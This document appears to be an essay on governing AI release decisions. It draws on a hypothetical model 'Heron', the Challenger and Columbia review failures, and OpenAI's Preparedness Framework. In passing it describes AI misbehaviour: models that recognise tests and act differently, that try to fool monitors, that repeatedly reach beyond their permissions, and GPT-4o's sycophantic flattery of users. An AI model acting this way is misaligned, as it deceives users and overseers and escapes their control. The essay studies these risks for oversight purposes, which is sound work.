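| Continue training | Is Heron doing anything that nobody can explain? | Scores and transcripts from copies saved during training | A score outside the forecast range, or behaviour still unexplained after two days | Research lead and head of the safety committee, together | Before Heron gets tools or network access |
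| Continue internal use | Is Heron trying to exceed its permissions? | Access logs | A second attempt | Engineer on duty, who pauses Heron first and reports afterwards | While the session is still running |
| Offer Heron to customers | Is Heron close to a capability threshold? | Best score that testers get with all the tools customers will have | A score within the safety margin | Safety committee | Before the company promises customers a date |
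| Release Heron publicly, or restrict it later | Can users get past the safeguards? | Attacks by hired testers, then logs of real use | One method that works on many kinds of dangerous request | Chief executive before launch, engineer on duty afterwards | Before launch, or within an hour of a user's first success |

The remaining questions concern the company's own readiness:

| Decision | Question | Indicator | Trigger | Recipient | Latest useful moment |
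|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release Heron publicly | What share of dangerous models would the tests catch? | Results on models that staff have made dangerous on purpose, and signs that Heron recognises tests | An estimate below 75%, or no estimate | Chief executive | Before she relies on Heron's results |
| Release Heron publicly | Which planned tests did testers skip, shorten or run without tools? | Test plan compared with test report | Any difference | Chief executive, on page one | Four weeks before launch |
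| Start or continue training | Could someone steal the weights? | Security audits, and records of data leaving the cluster | A known route to the weights, or a transfer nobody can explain | Head of security, who can disconnect the cluster | Before training starts, or before the transfer finishes |
| Give Heron more internal work | Do experts still check what Heron changes? | Share of changes to the training system that an expert has read | Less than 90% in any week | Safety committee | Before the next model's training begins |
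| Veto a release | Does anyone who worked on Heron object? | Signed or anonymous objections | One objection from someone with first-hand knowledge | Board's safety committee, in the objector's own words | The committee's last meeting before launch |
| Widen anyone's access | Can staff still switch Heron off in time? | Result of the latest drill | A slow drill, or none since the system last changed | Chief executive | Before the new access begins |

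Nobody has to consider all ten questions at once. Bolton and Prescott suggest prioritizing the questions that bear on the next decision and dropping those that no longer matter. When the chief executive considers a public release, she needs answers about safeguards, test quality, missing tests and the shutdown drill. The other questions are for different people or earlier decisions.

Each answer goes to the person who can act on it, who may not be the most senior. Joint Staff J7 warns that a headquarters slows its subordinates when it keeps collecting information for decisions it has already delegated. If the engineer on duty pauses Heron at night, the research lead can read about it in the morning.

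The deadline for reporting missing tests is four weeks before launch because a full round of testing takes that long. With that much notice, the testers can finish before the launch date, whereas a chief executive who learns about the missing tests the night before can only postpone the launch or accept the risk.

To answer the question about unexplained behaviour, the company needs a forecast to compare Heron with. Belfield points out that a model's expected capability should roughly fit the computing power, data and time used to train it, and that a mismatch should prompt questions. He was writing about what companies could tell governments, but a research lead can make the same comparison every week. He also mentions a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation, which the company could use as the standard for an audit before training starts.

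Charnock and colleagues, who also wrote about disclosure to outsiders, would ask developers whether they have tried to make a model fool its monitors and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. Both questions are also useful inside the company. A description of the safeguards is poor evidence that they work. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

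Staff dissent is the hardest item to set a trigger for. On this list, a single informed objection gets a hearing before the board's committee but doesn't block the release, since otherwise every tester would have a veto. The trigger could still fail if employees keep quiet because they fear for their jobs, or if so many object to every release that the committee stops reading their objections.

### What a test is worth

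A fact belongs on the list if it could change a decision, and one can sometimes calculate the value of knowing it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Heron is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100, in any unit, and releasing a safe one causes no loss. Holding Heron back causes a loss of 3 either way.

Without a test, releasing Heron has an expected loss of 10 percent of 100, or 10. Holding it has a loss of 3, so the company should hold. With these losses, release is the better choice only when the chance of danger is below 3 percent.

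Now the company can buy a test that clears 90 percent of safe models. Whether it should depends on how many dangerous ones the test catches. It helps to imagine 1,000 models like Heron, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe:

| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 20 | 40 |
| Safe models that pass | 810 | 810 |
| Chance that a model which passed is dangerous | 20 / 830 = 2.4% | 40 / 850 = 4.7% |
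| Expected cost of releasing a model that passed | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Cost of holding it | 3 | 3 |
| Better choice after a pass | Release | Hold |
| Average cost per model with the better choice | (20 × 100 + 170 × 3) / 1,000 = 2.51 | 3 |

With the better test, the company releases the 830 models that pass and holds the 170 that fail. Its average cost falls from 3 to about 2.5, so it should pay up to 0.49 for the test, including the cost of any delay.

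The weaker test is worth nothing because it doesn't change what the company should do. Without testing, the company would hold every model. A model that fails is more likely to be dangerous than before the test, so the company should still hold it, and it should also hold a model that passes. If it released the models that passed, it would lose an average of (40 × 100 + 150 × 3) / 1,000, or 4.45 per model, which is worse than never testing.

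To find the break-even point, let *s* be the share of dangerous models that the test catches. Then 100(1 − *s*) dangerous models pass, along with 810 safe ones. Releasing all of them costs the same as holding them when

100 × 100(1 − *s*) = 3 × [100(1 − *s*) + 810].

This simplifies to 9,700(1 − *s*) = 2,430, so 1 − *s* is about 0.25 and *s* is about 75 percent. Improving the test saves nothing until it catches 75 percent of dangerous models, and each extra percentage point after that saves about 0.1.

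This is why the list has a question about the tests. Suppose the chief executive thinks her test is equally likely to catch 80 percent or 60 percent of dangerous models. The average is 70 percent, so a pass leaves a 3.6 percent chance that Heron is dangerous, and she should hold it. If someone can show her that the figure is 80 percent, a pass justifies release. But if she believes it is 80 percent when it is only 60 because the testers lacked tools, she'll release a model that she should have held.

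News about Heron itself can have the same effect. If unexplained behaviour during training raises the chance of danger from 10 to 20 percent, the test must catch about 89 percent of dangerous models for a pass to justify release. The current test catches 80 percent, so it is no longer good enough, even though the test itself hasn't changed.

No fixed level of confidence would have worked for these cases. Spinuzzi mentions a 1984 Army manual that let staff treat most questions about the enemy as answered once they had information that was 80 percent likely to be correct. A Heron that passes the weaker test is about 95 percent likely to be safe, but the company should still delay its release, because releasing an unsafe model would do much more harm than waiting.

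In practice, nobody knows the chance that a new model is dangerous to within a few percentage points, and a held model can still do harm if staff keep using it internally. The answer also depends on whose losses the company counts. If outsiders would bear 80 of the 100 and the company ignores that share, the expected loss from releasing Heron untested is only 2, which looks smaller than the loss from holding it.

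### Where a laboratory differs from a headquarters

A general approves the list, receives the answers and gives an order that subordinates must carry out, but Heron's company divides those powers. If the chief executive alone approved all ten questions, she would also be choosing what the board hears. Managers made that choice at Boeing, so its directors got mostly favourable reports. The closest equivalent to the military rule is for whoever holds each decision right to approve the questions that inform that decision. The board's committee would write the questions that inform its veto, including any that management finds awkward.

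Armies also have a good idea of what an attack looks like before it starts, but nobody has a comparable list of what a dangerous model does during training. Commanders have sometimes faced similar uncertainty. Spinuzzi interviewed Colonel Gregory Fontenot, who took a brigade to Bosnia in December 1995 to enforce a peace agreement. Fontenot began with questions tied to decisions he expected to make, but soon abandoned them because he couldn't predict his decisions or know when answers would come. He started asking instead about the local economy and culture, and whether his brigade was having any effect.

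A developer has an easier job in one respect, because it knows months ahead that it must decide on internal use, a limited release and a public release. When something odd happens between those decisions, it is in Fontenot's position. The question about behaviour that nobody can explain has to break the Army's rule about naming a specific fact, because it is meant to cover signs like those that OpenAI saw in May 2026 but did not understand until July.

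Answers about a commander's own forces are usually reliable, which Spinuzzi gives as the reason the Army has many rules for questions about the enemy and none specifically for questions about its own side. A laboratory should not count on its own answers being as reliable. The people who know whether the tests are complete often work for managers who want to launch, and a tester under pressure can report "nearly finished" as "finished" without feeling that he has lied. Military units like to look ready too, so the difference is one of degree. Somebody outside the launch team should compare the test plan with the report.

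The evidence about Heron is a bigger problem. An intelligence officer can check a prisoner's story against aerial photographs, but Heron's testers rely mostly on Heron's own behaviour, which may change when it recognises a test. This also makes the 80 percent in the calculation less reliable. Testers can estimate that figure by testing models they have deliberately made dangerous, but a model that became dangerous without anyone noticing may be harder to catch. Nobody can measure the catch rate for such models without first knowing which ones they are.

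Army officers argued for decades over whether to plan around what an enemy can do or what he intends to do. In 1936 Major Edwin Schwien argued for planning around capabilities, because he thought a commander who had settled on a theory of the enemy's intentions would read every later report as support for it. Good behaviour in tests can mislead a developer in the same way, if the developer settles on a theory of what Heron is inclined to do and reads later evidence to fit. But a developer that looked only at capabilities might never release a powerful model, since any powerful model could do serious harm if it were inclined to.

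Brigadier General Phillip Davidson, who ran US military intelligence in Vietnam from 1967, took a middle position, first assessing what the enemy could do and then estimating what they would do. That order makes sense for Heron as well. The company would first limit Heron's permissions according to the harm Heron could do with them, and would loosen the limits only after seeing Heron behave well in both tests and monitored work.

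## The Challenger launch decision and the limits of go/no-go reviews

A list of critical questions helps only if the people who know the answers pass them on. NASA had a thorough system for asking such questions before each space shuttle flight. In January 1986 its managers asked several times whether anyone saw a reason not to launch the shuttle Challenger. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, argued against it, but the two most senior officials in the launch decision never heard about their objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

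The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) took testimony from the people involved. The transcripts are unusually good evidence of how a review can fail while nearly everyone follows the procedure.

### Four levels of review

NASA reviewed each flight from the bottom up, and its levels ran from IV to I:

| Level | Who | Task | What they knew about the engineers' objection at launch |
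|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Morton Thiokol and other contractors | Certify their hardware in writing | Engineers had objected and managers had overruled them |
| III | Project managers at NASA's centres | Check the contractors' work | The booster managers had heard the objection and its withdrawal |
| II | Arnold Aldrich, manager of the shuttle programme | Confirm that all the parts were ready | Nothing |
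| I | Jesse Moore, head of space flight at headquarters | Chair the final review, about two weeks before launch | Nothing |

From 48 hours before launch, a mission management team took over and asked people to report any new concern.

The boosters were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. NASA had known since 1982 that the second ring might not work as a backup, so the failure of one joint could destroy the shuttle.

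Senior managers received less information about the rings than the managers below them. After a cold flight in January 1985 damaged several joints, managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, saw an 18-page analysis that warned about low temperatures. By the time the analysis reached Level I, it was a single chart that didn't mention temperature. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, placed a formal constraint on launches because of ring damage, then waived it for six flights in a row. Aldrich and Moore knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. Five days before Challenger's launch, staff marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called a mistake.

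NASA also had a system for reporting anomalies from each flight. Aldrich found afterwards that Marshall had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody had entered it. Headquarters did get one detailed briefing on the erosion, in August 1985. The briefing ended with the advice that it was safe to keep flying, but the Rogers Commission thought the information presented should have led to repairs before the next flight.

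### The night of 27 January

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida would fall far below freezing overnight, with about 26°F (−3°C) expected at launch time. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, compared the effect to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the first ring took too long to close the gap, hot gas might get past it when the second ring could no longer seal.

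The coldest earlier flight was in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C). Gas blackened the grease behind one of them along nearly a third of its circumference. In Thiokol's bench tests that year, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened, one at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had still not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

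At about 8:45 p.m., 34 people in Utah, Florida and Alabama joined a conference call. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch until the rings reached 53°F, the lowest temperature at which they had flown.

Marshall's managers objected. They doubted that temperature explained the damage, because a flight at 75°F had also leaked soot. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had leaked much more, but he couldn't quantify his concern when they asked. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled at the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

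Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, tried again with a sketch and photographs, and gave up when they saw they were making no progress. Thiokol's senior manager, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch. When Thiokol came back on the line with its new position, Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

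Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that this was impossible. Damaged rings had held on earlier flights, so nobody could prove they would fail on this one.

The engineers could have made a stronger case with the data they had. The discussion that night compared only the flights with damaged rings, which were scattered between 53°F and 75°F in no clear pattern. Adding the undamaged flights reveals one:

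| Ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damaged rings |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 24 flights were all among the seven with damage would be (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about 1 in 300.

Even this would not have proved that the joint would fail. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) later estimated that a launch at 31°F carried at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic joint failure, compared with about 2 percent at 60°F. That is a terrible risk to take with seven lives, but an engineer who had calculated it that evening would still have had only a probability to present.

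### Who heard what

Reinartz told the Commission that he had decided not to take the matter to Level II. His deputy had suggested earlier in the evening that he alert Aldrich. At about 11:30 p.m., Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich and discussed ice on the launch pad and the ships that would recover the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy's reason was that no written launch rule covered the temperature of the joint. Nobody had broken a rule, so Aldrich had nothing to waive, and the booster managers had settled the question among themselves.

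Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, kept arguing for a delay after the conference ended. NASA's managers told him that the decision was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation.

Another warning did reach Aldrich the next morning. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's crewed orbiter, feared that ice from the launch pad might hit the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles. The head of its space division told his staff in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell considered the launch unsafe. In the meeting with Aldrich, one of them said only that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich asked each contractor and manager for a position, took Rockwell's answer as a reservation and went ahead. The ice played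 no part in the accident, but the Commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and the decision to launch questionable. *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes a complaint from the hearings that too many people had voted "maybe", and that NASA should make people take a stand and record it.

### Two explanations

The Commission concluded that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice to please a major customer. It also thought both organisations had accepted more and more risk because earlier flights had survived, which Feynman compared to Russian roulette.

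The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first read the case in much the same way. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she went to the National Archives expecting to study managers who had knowingly broken rules, but found that they had consistently followed them. She explained the decision by what she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people accept one small departure from what they expected, then use it as the standard for judging the next.

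The designers expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings at all. On the shuttle's second flight, gas burned away 0.053 inches of one. Engineers later calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and found in a laboratory test that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. Some flights came back with little or no damage, which seemed to confirm that the engineers understood the problem. In April 1985 a ring in the joint next to the nozzle lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. The engineers blamed a leak test that had used too little pressure. They raised the test pressure, and NASA kept flying the shuttle.

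Vaughan's account and the Commission's suggest different remedies. Stricter reporting rules should help if managers hide a problem they know is serious, but will change little if managers sincerely believe the problem is normal and so see nothing serious to report. Mulloy's testimony fits Vaughan's account because he openly defended his actions as ordinary practice.

Vaughan's account fits Thiokol's engineers less well. Boisjoly had warned Lund in writing in July 1985 that a joint failure could cost lives, so the managers had heard the opposite view from someone who knew the hardware. Charles Perrow, another sociologist, objected that Vaughan attributed to culture what was really managers using their power over engineers. Perrow's explanation seems better for the half-hour in which four managers overruled the engineers who knew the seals best, but Vaughan better explains why those managers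 found the engineers' case so weak.

### Columbia, and what NASA changed

NASA's safety staff was in no position to challenge the Marshall Space Flight Center. The Rogers Commission found that the chief engineer at headquarters, who managed the agency's safety programme, had a staff of 20. Only two of them worked on shuttle safety and reliability, one for a quarter of the time and the other for a tenth.

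When NASA reorganised after the accident, it allowed only the director of the whole shuttle programme to waive a launch constraint, according to its *Implementation of the Recommendations*. Safety staff joined the main launch meetings, which NASA recorded. Each project manager and contractor had to sign a certificate of readiness and reaffirm it the day before launch.

In January 2003, during the launch of another shuttle, Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for satellite pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. Managers blocked the request, partly because it had not gone through the proper channels, and expected the engineers to show that the damage was dangerous. Columbia broke apart on its return, killing its crew of seven.

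Vaughan worked on the official investigation into the loss of Columbia, which concluded that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. In a chapter for a history of spaceflight published by NASA (2006), she writes that foam had damaged the shuttle's tiles since its first flight in 1981, and that NASA had treated this as a maintenance problem from the start. Worried engineers had left a trail of memos before Challenger, but there was no such trail before Columbia's last flight, so a rule protecting dissenters would not have applied to anyone.

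She also explains why the earlier reforms had not lasted. NASA created a headquarters safety office but gave it no direct authority over the safety offices at its centres, which still got their funding from the activities they were checking. Budget cuts then reduced the safety staff again, construction of the International Space Station put pressure on the schedule, and each successful flight made the cuts look reasonable.

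The Columbia investigators therefore called for an independent technical authority, a body outside the shuttle programme that would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA now has separate lines of authority for engineering, safety and crew health, which programme managers don't fund. It also has a formal process that lets someone who disagrees with a decision require a review at the next level up. Both sides write down the facts they agree on and the points they dispute, and the matter can go as far as the head of the agency. Some of the outside reviewers who followed NASA's response wrote, in a report carried by SpaceRef, that weak leadership had made these reforms slower and more expensive than necessary.

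The launch poll was in use before either accident. Before a rocket launches, the person in charge asks each station for a "go" or "no-go", and a single "no-go" holds the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend it as a model for AI companies because the person who says no doesn't have to win an argument. If a launch poll had included Thiokol's engineers, Boisjoly could have stopped the launch by answering "no-go".

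A go/no-go review works best during a countdown, when each controller compares readings with written limits. It works differently when the question is how much risk to accept. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both voted "no-go" on the second shuttle flight after Columbia because they were still worried about foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and decided to fly anyway. Neither appealed, since the crew could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle, and the flight ended safely. Unlike Moore in 1986, Griffin made his decision knowing that there were objections.

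### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s researchers at Berkeley, including the political scientist Todd La Porte, began studying organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant.

La Porte writes in the same NASA volume that these organisations had highly skilled staff, strict quality checks and spare capacity. They let the people who knew most about a problem make the decisions, and they rewarded staff for reporting errors, including their own. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor who sees something wrong on deck can suspend landings. La Porte adds that such organisations need outsiders watching them and must also do their job. A space agency that never launched anything would be safe but would fail at its job.

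Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that some systems have so many interacting parts, and problems spread through them so quickly, that serious accidents are inevitable however well people run them. Extra safety devices make such systems more complicated and create new ways for them to fail. Managers also face contradictory demands, because they need local judgement to handle surprises and central control to contain fast-spreading problems.

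The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of near misses in a record that had looked like a success for high reliability because it included no accidental nuclear detonation. Some of the near misses came from the safety measures themselves. For example, the Air Force kept a bomber circling near a missile-warning radar in Greenland so its crew could report whether the station had really been attacked. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If a bomb had detonated and destroyed the station, the accident could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack. Sagan also found that military units had reasons to play down their mistakes, which made it hard for anyone to learn from them.

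The Berkeley researchers never claimed that good practices make accidents impossible, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears. But Sagan's findings make a clean record weaker evidence that an organisation is safe, because such a record may also come from luck and poor reporting.

Writers on AI have mostly taken the optimistic side. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that nobody should use AI in high-risk settings unless the people around it work as a high-reliability organisation. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) opens its discussion of organisational risk with Challenger and recommends high-reliability practices to AI laboratories.

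One objection is that carriers and power plants run machines whose behaviour people have studied for decades, while an AI laboratory keeps building new ones. Companies that design computer chips or self-driving cars may be a closer comparison. They often have a separate checking team, sometimes larger than the design team, whose members are rewarded for finding serious faults before the product ships.

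### A launch poll for Heron

A rocket does little harm until someone launches it, but Heron will have been in internal use for months before its public release. A poll on release day would come too late to prevent any harm done in that time. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. The company could hold a poll each time it gives Heron more access, but between polls it would still depend on an engineer who can pause Heron at night. However, a company that serves its model can withdraw it after release, whereas nobody can shut down a solid-fuel booster once it is burning.

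A flight controller can also check a reading against a written limit, while nobody has established safe limits for a model like Heron. But NASA had no written limit for the temperature of the joint either, and Thiokol's engineers didn't know at what temperature it would fail. They proposed staying within the temperature range in which it had already flown. Heron's company could adopt the same rule and limit Heron to the tools, permissions and task lengths with which testers have observed it. The rule is weaker for a model, because every new model is in effect a new vehicle, and its tested range covers many variables instead of just temperature. The rule still favours widening access in small steps, each of which extends the tested range.

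The harm a delay can do to the company is a harder problem. NASA could have waited a few days for warmer weather with little harm, and no competitor would have overtaken it. If Heron's company waits a month, a rival may release first, and the world may be no safer for the delay. Someone whose single vote can set the company back that much will be tempted to say "maybe", and managers will be tempted to give the votes to people who seldom say no. One compromise is to let the person at any station hold the release for a few days without giving a reason. After that, the chief executive may overrule the hold, but only in writing and only after telling the board's safety committee.

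The burden of proof works almost the same way in AI. Testers found nothing dangerous in Heron's shortened tests. Having less time to find problems helps the case for release if the chief executive asks whether anyone has shown that Heron is dangerous, but hurts it if she asks whether anyone has shown that Heron is safe enough for this release. She can't demand absolute proof of safety, or the company would never release anything, so the company has to decide beforehand what evidence would be enough.

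The need for a direct route for dissent also applies to AI, because it depends on people rather than on the machine. Reinartz asked 34 people a general question and took silence as agreement. Heron's company should ask the head of testing, the head of security and the other stations by name, and count "we can't assure it" as a no. Nobody at Thiokol telephoned Aldrich directly. At Heron's company, a tester whose manager has overruled her should be able to telephone the chief executive herself.

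None of this helps if nobody is worried. The first time Heron tries to access a system outside its permissions, the engineer on duty pauses it and investigates. By the tenth time, the engineer may log it as a known behaviour in an entry that nobody reads. The company can slow this loss of concern by continuing to count such events after someone has explained them, and by having a person outside the team compare the count with what the company expected when Heron first went into use.

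## OpenAI's review stages: one release that went ahead and one that was held back

OpenAI's main safety reviewers, the Safety Advisory Group, cannot hold back a model on their own. The group, a committee of leaders from across the company, assesses a new model and recommends what to do about it. The chief executive makes the decision and may do so without the group. Only the board can overrule him.

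OpenAI has changed these arrangements several times since 2023, and outsiders can judge how they work mainly from a few release decisions. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, although some of its expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users. In September 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly on tests of whether it stayed within its permissions and reported its work honestly.

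### Who decides

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a few weeks after its board tried to remove Altman. A Preparedness team would study the risks of new models and send regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI was creating to advise its leaders and the board. The leaders would decide, and the board could reverse their decisions. The framework also set a fairly strict limit on releases. According to The Edge Singapore, the team would rate each model's risks as low, medium, high or critical, and the company would release only models rated medium or low.

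In September 2024 the board's Safety and Security Committee became an independent body that could delay a release over safety concerns, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Altman, one of its first members, was no longer on it.

The second version of the framework, from April 2025, dropped the four ratings. OpenAI now tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI can release a model that reaches High to customers once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development.

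Under the old rules, testers reran the capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on. OpenAI later decided this was a flawed way to judge safeguards, and it now assesses each one separately. That should produce better evidence, but it is much harder for an outsider to check whether safeguards are sufficient than it was to ask whether a model was rated medium.

The Safety Advisory Group receives two reports. The Capabilities Report contains the results of automated tests and anything that affects how to interpret them. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or attacks by human experts. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the evidence that each safeguard works, the residual risk, and any notable limitations in the information. Heron's shortened tests would be listed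 among those limitations. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a narrower release.

It also considers marginal risk. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. Before doing so, it must judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also admit the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

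Appendix B of the framework divides the decision rights as follows:

| Who | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Assess capabilities and residual risk, and recommend what to do | Leadership appoints its members and its chair, and can decide without it |
| Chief executive, or a person he designates | Make every final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk | The board can reverse the decision |
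| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Review decisions, and require reports and information from leadership | The appendix gives the committee no veto of its own |
| Board | Reverse a decision or order a different course | It acts "where necessary", a condition the appendix doesn't define |

OpenAI says that the advisory group cannot "filibuster". This is defensible, because a committee that can stall a release without taking responsibility for it will tend to do so. The rule also makes one person clearly accountable. But that person chooses his own advisers, and nothing in the appendix requires anyone to tell the board when he rejects their advice. The board's committee can demand any report, but only if it knows there is something to ask about, a difficulty OpenAI's directors also had in 2022.

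In practice the committee has more power than the appendix gives it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured the committee's right to require safety measures, including halting a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had often asked for more data before a final review, which also delayed models. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, found this encouraging but noted that the committee consists of part-time directors and has no publicly known staff of its own. As of September 2026, all of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which decisions count as safety and security decisions, so the extent of the committee's power is unclear.

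In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. The framework refers readers back to Appendix B for who decides.

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. The newer document is weaker in that it mostly covers models OpenAI has released to outsiders, makes outside testing optional, and has no rule to stop developing a Critical model. But it is broader in that it counts an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe, and it covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, so the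 company now has two definitions of severe harm and one decision procedure.

The November 2026 rules add one review gate before internal use and another before outside access. The first matters because, once a model passes it, staff can let the model use the wider internet and the company's chat system, code and internal infrastructure, IT之家 reported. But OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. It didn't name the person who approves a model for internal use or say which models the group must review.

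### A threshold without a standard

Under the 2025 framework, if a model reached a Critical threshold, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The company had not yet written that standard, but expected to do so before any of its models reached the threshold.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have Critical cybersecurity skills. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. By then it had slowed some of its training. It gave no date for the new version and does not appear to have published one. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical model. Quotations in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* show that the November safety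 documentation for its successor, GPT-6.2, still used the existing High and Critical thresholds.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists its safeguards for Astra: stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment evaluation that the model had to pass before internal use. OpenAI thereby arguably specified the safeguards its framework called for, but Not For Private Gain objects that the company improvised them when it needed them. This objection seems right, even if the measures were good. OpenAI had decided in advance when safeguards would be required but not what they would be, so people who already had a model they wanted to release also worked out what would make it safe enough.

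One rule from August fixes both. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the research lead would have had to justify letting Heron run, instead of the engineer who watched it at night having to justify stopping it.

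### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Safety Advisory Group depends on the people who write its reports. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in other teams. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, written for The Next Web, and concluded that no single team now had a complete view.

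"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told the site the next day, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment first. It also noted that the division of work by subject was not in dispute and that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. In October, Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards* still reported, citing the news site CTech, that OpenAI had disbanded the team. It added that, according to the company, other teams had taken over the work.

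The two sides may be describing the same arrangement, which wasn't entirely new. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete for its article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* that preparedness work was already spread across several teams and that the Safety Advisory Group now handled all the governance. The head of the preparedness team had just left the post to work on healthcare, and OpenAI had moved his predecessor to other research the previous summer.

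For a release decision, whether somebody has to combine the team's findings matters more than what the team is called. A model that is slightly too good at cyberattacks, slightly too good at avoiding monitors and slightly dishonest might satisfy three specialists separately and still be a bad model to release. Jain's position would let one person see all three results. The 2023 framework gave the Preparedness team the job of combining them, but the 2025 version doesn't assign it to anyone below the advisory group.

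### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI described the GPT-4o update in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025). ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time. The company had changed GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness several times in the previous year, and this looked like another routine improvement. Among other changes, OpenAI trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI later thought these ratings had weakened an older training signal that limited flattery.

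Before the release, the company had three kinds of evidence:

- Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used for deciding on releases measured flattery.
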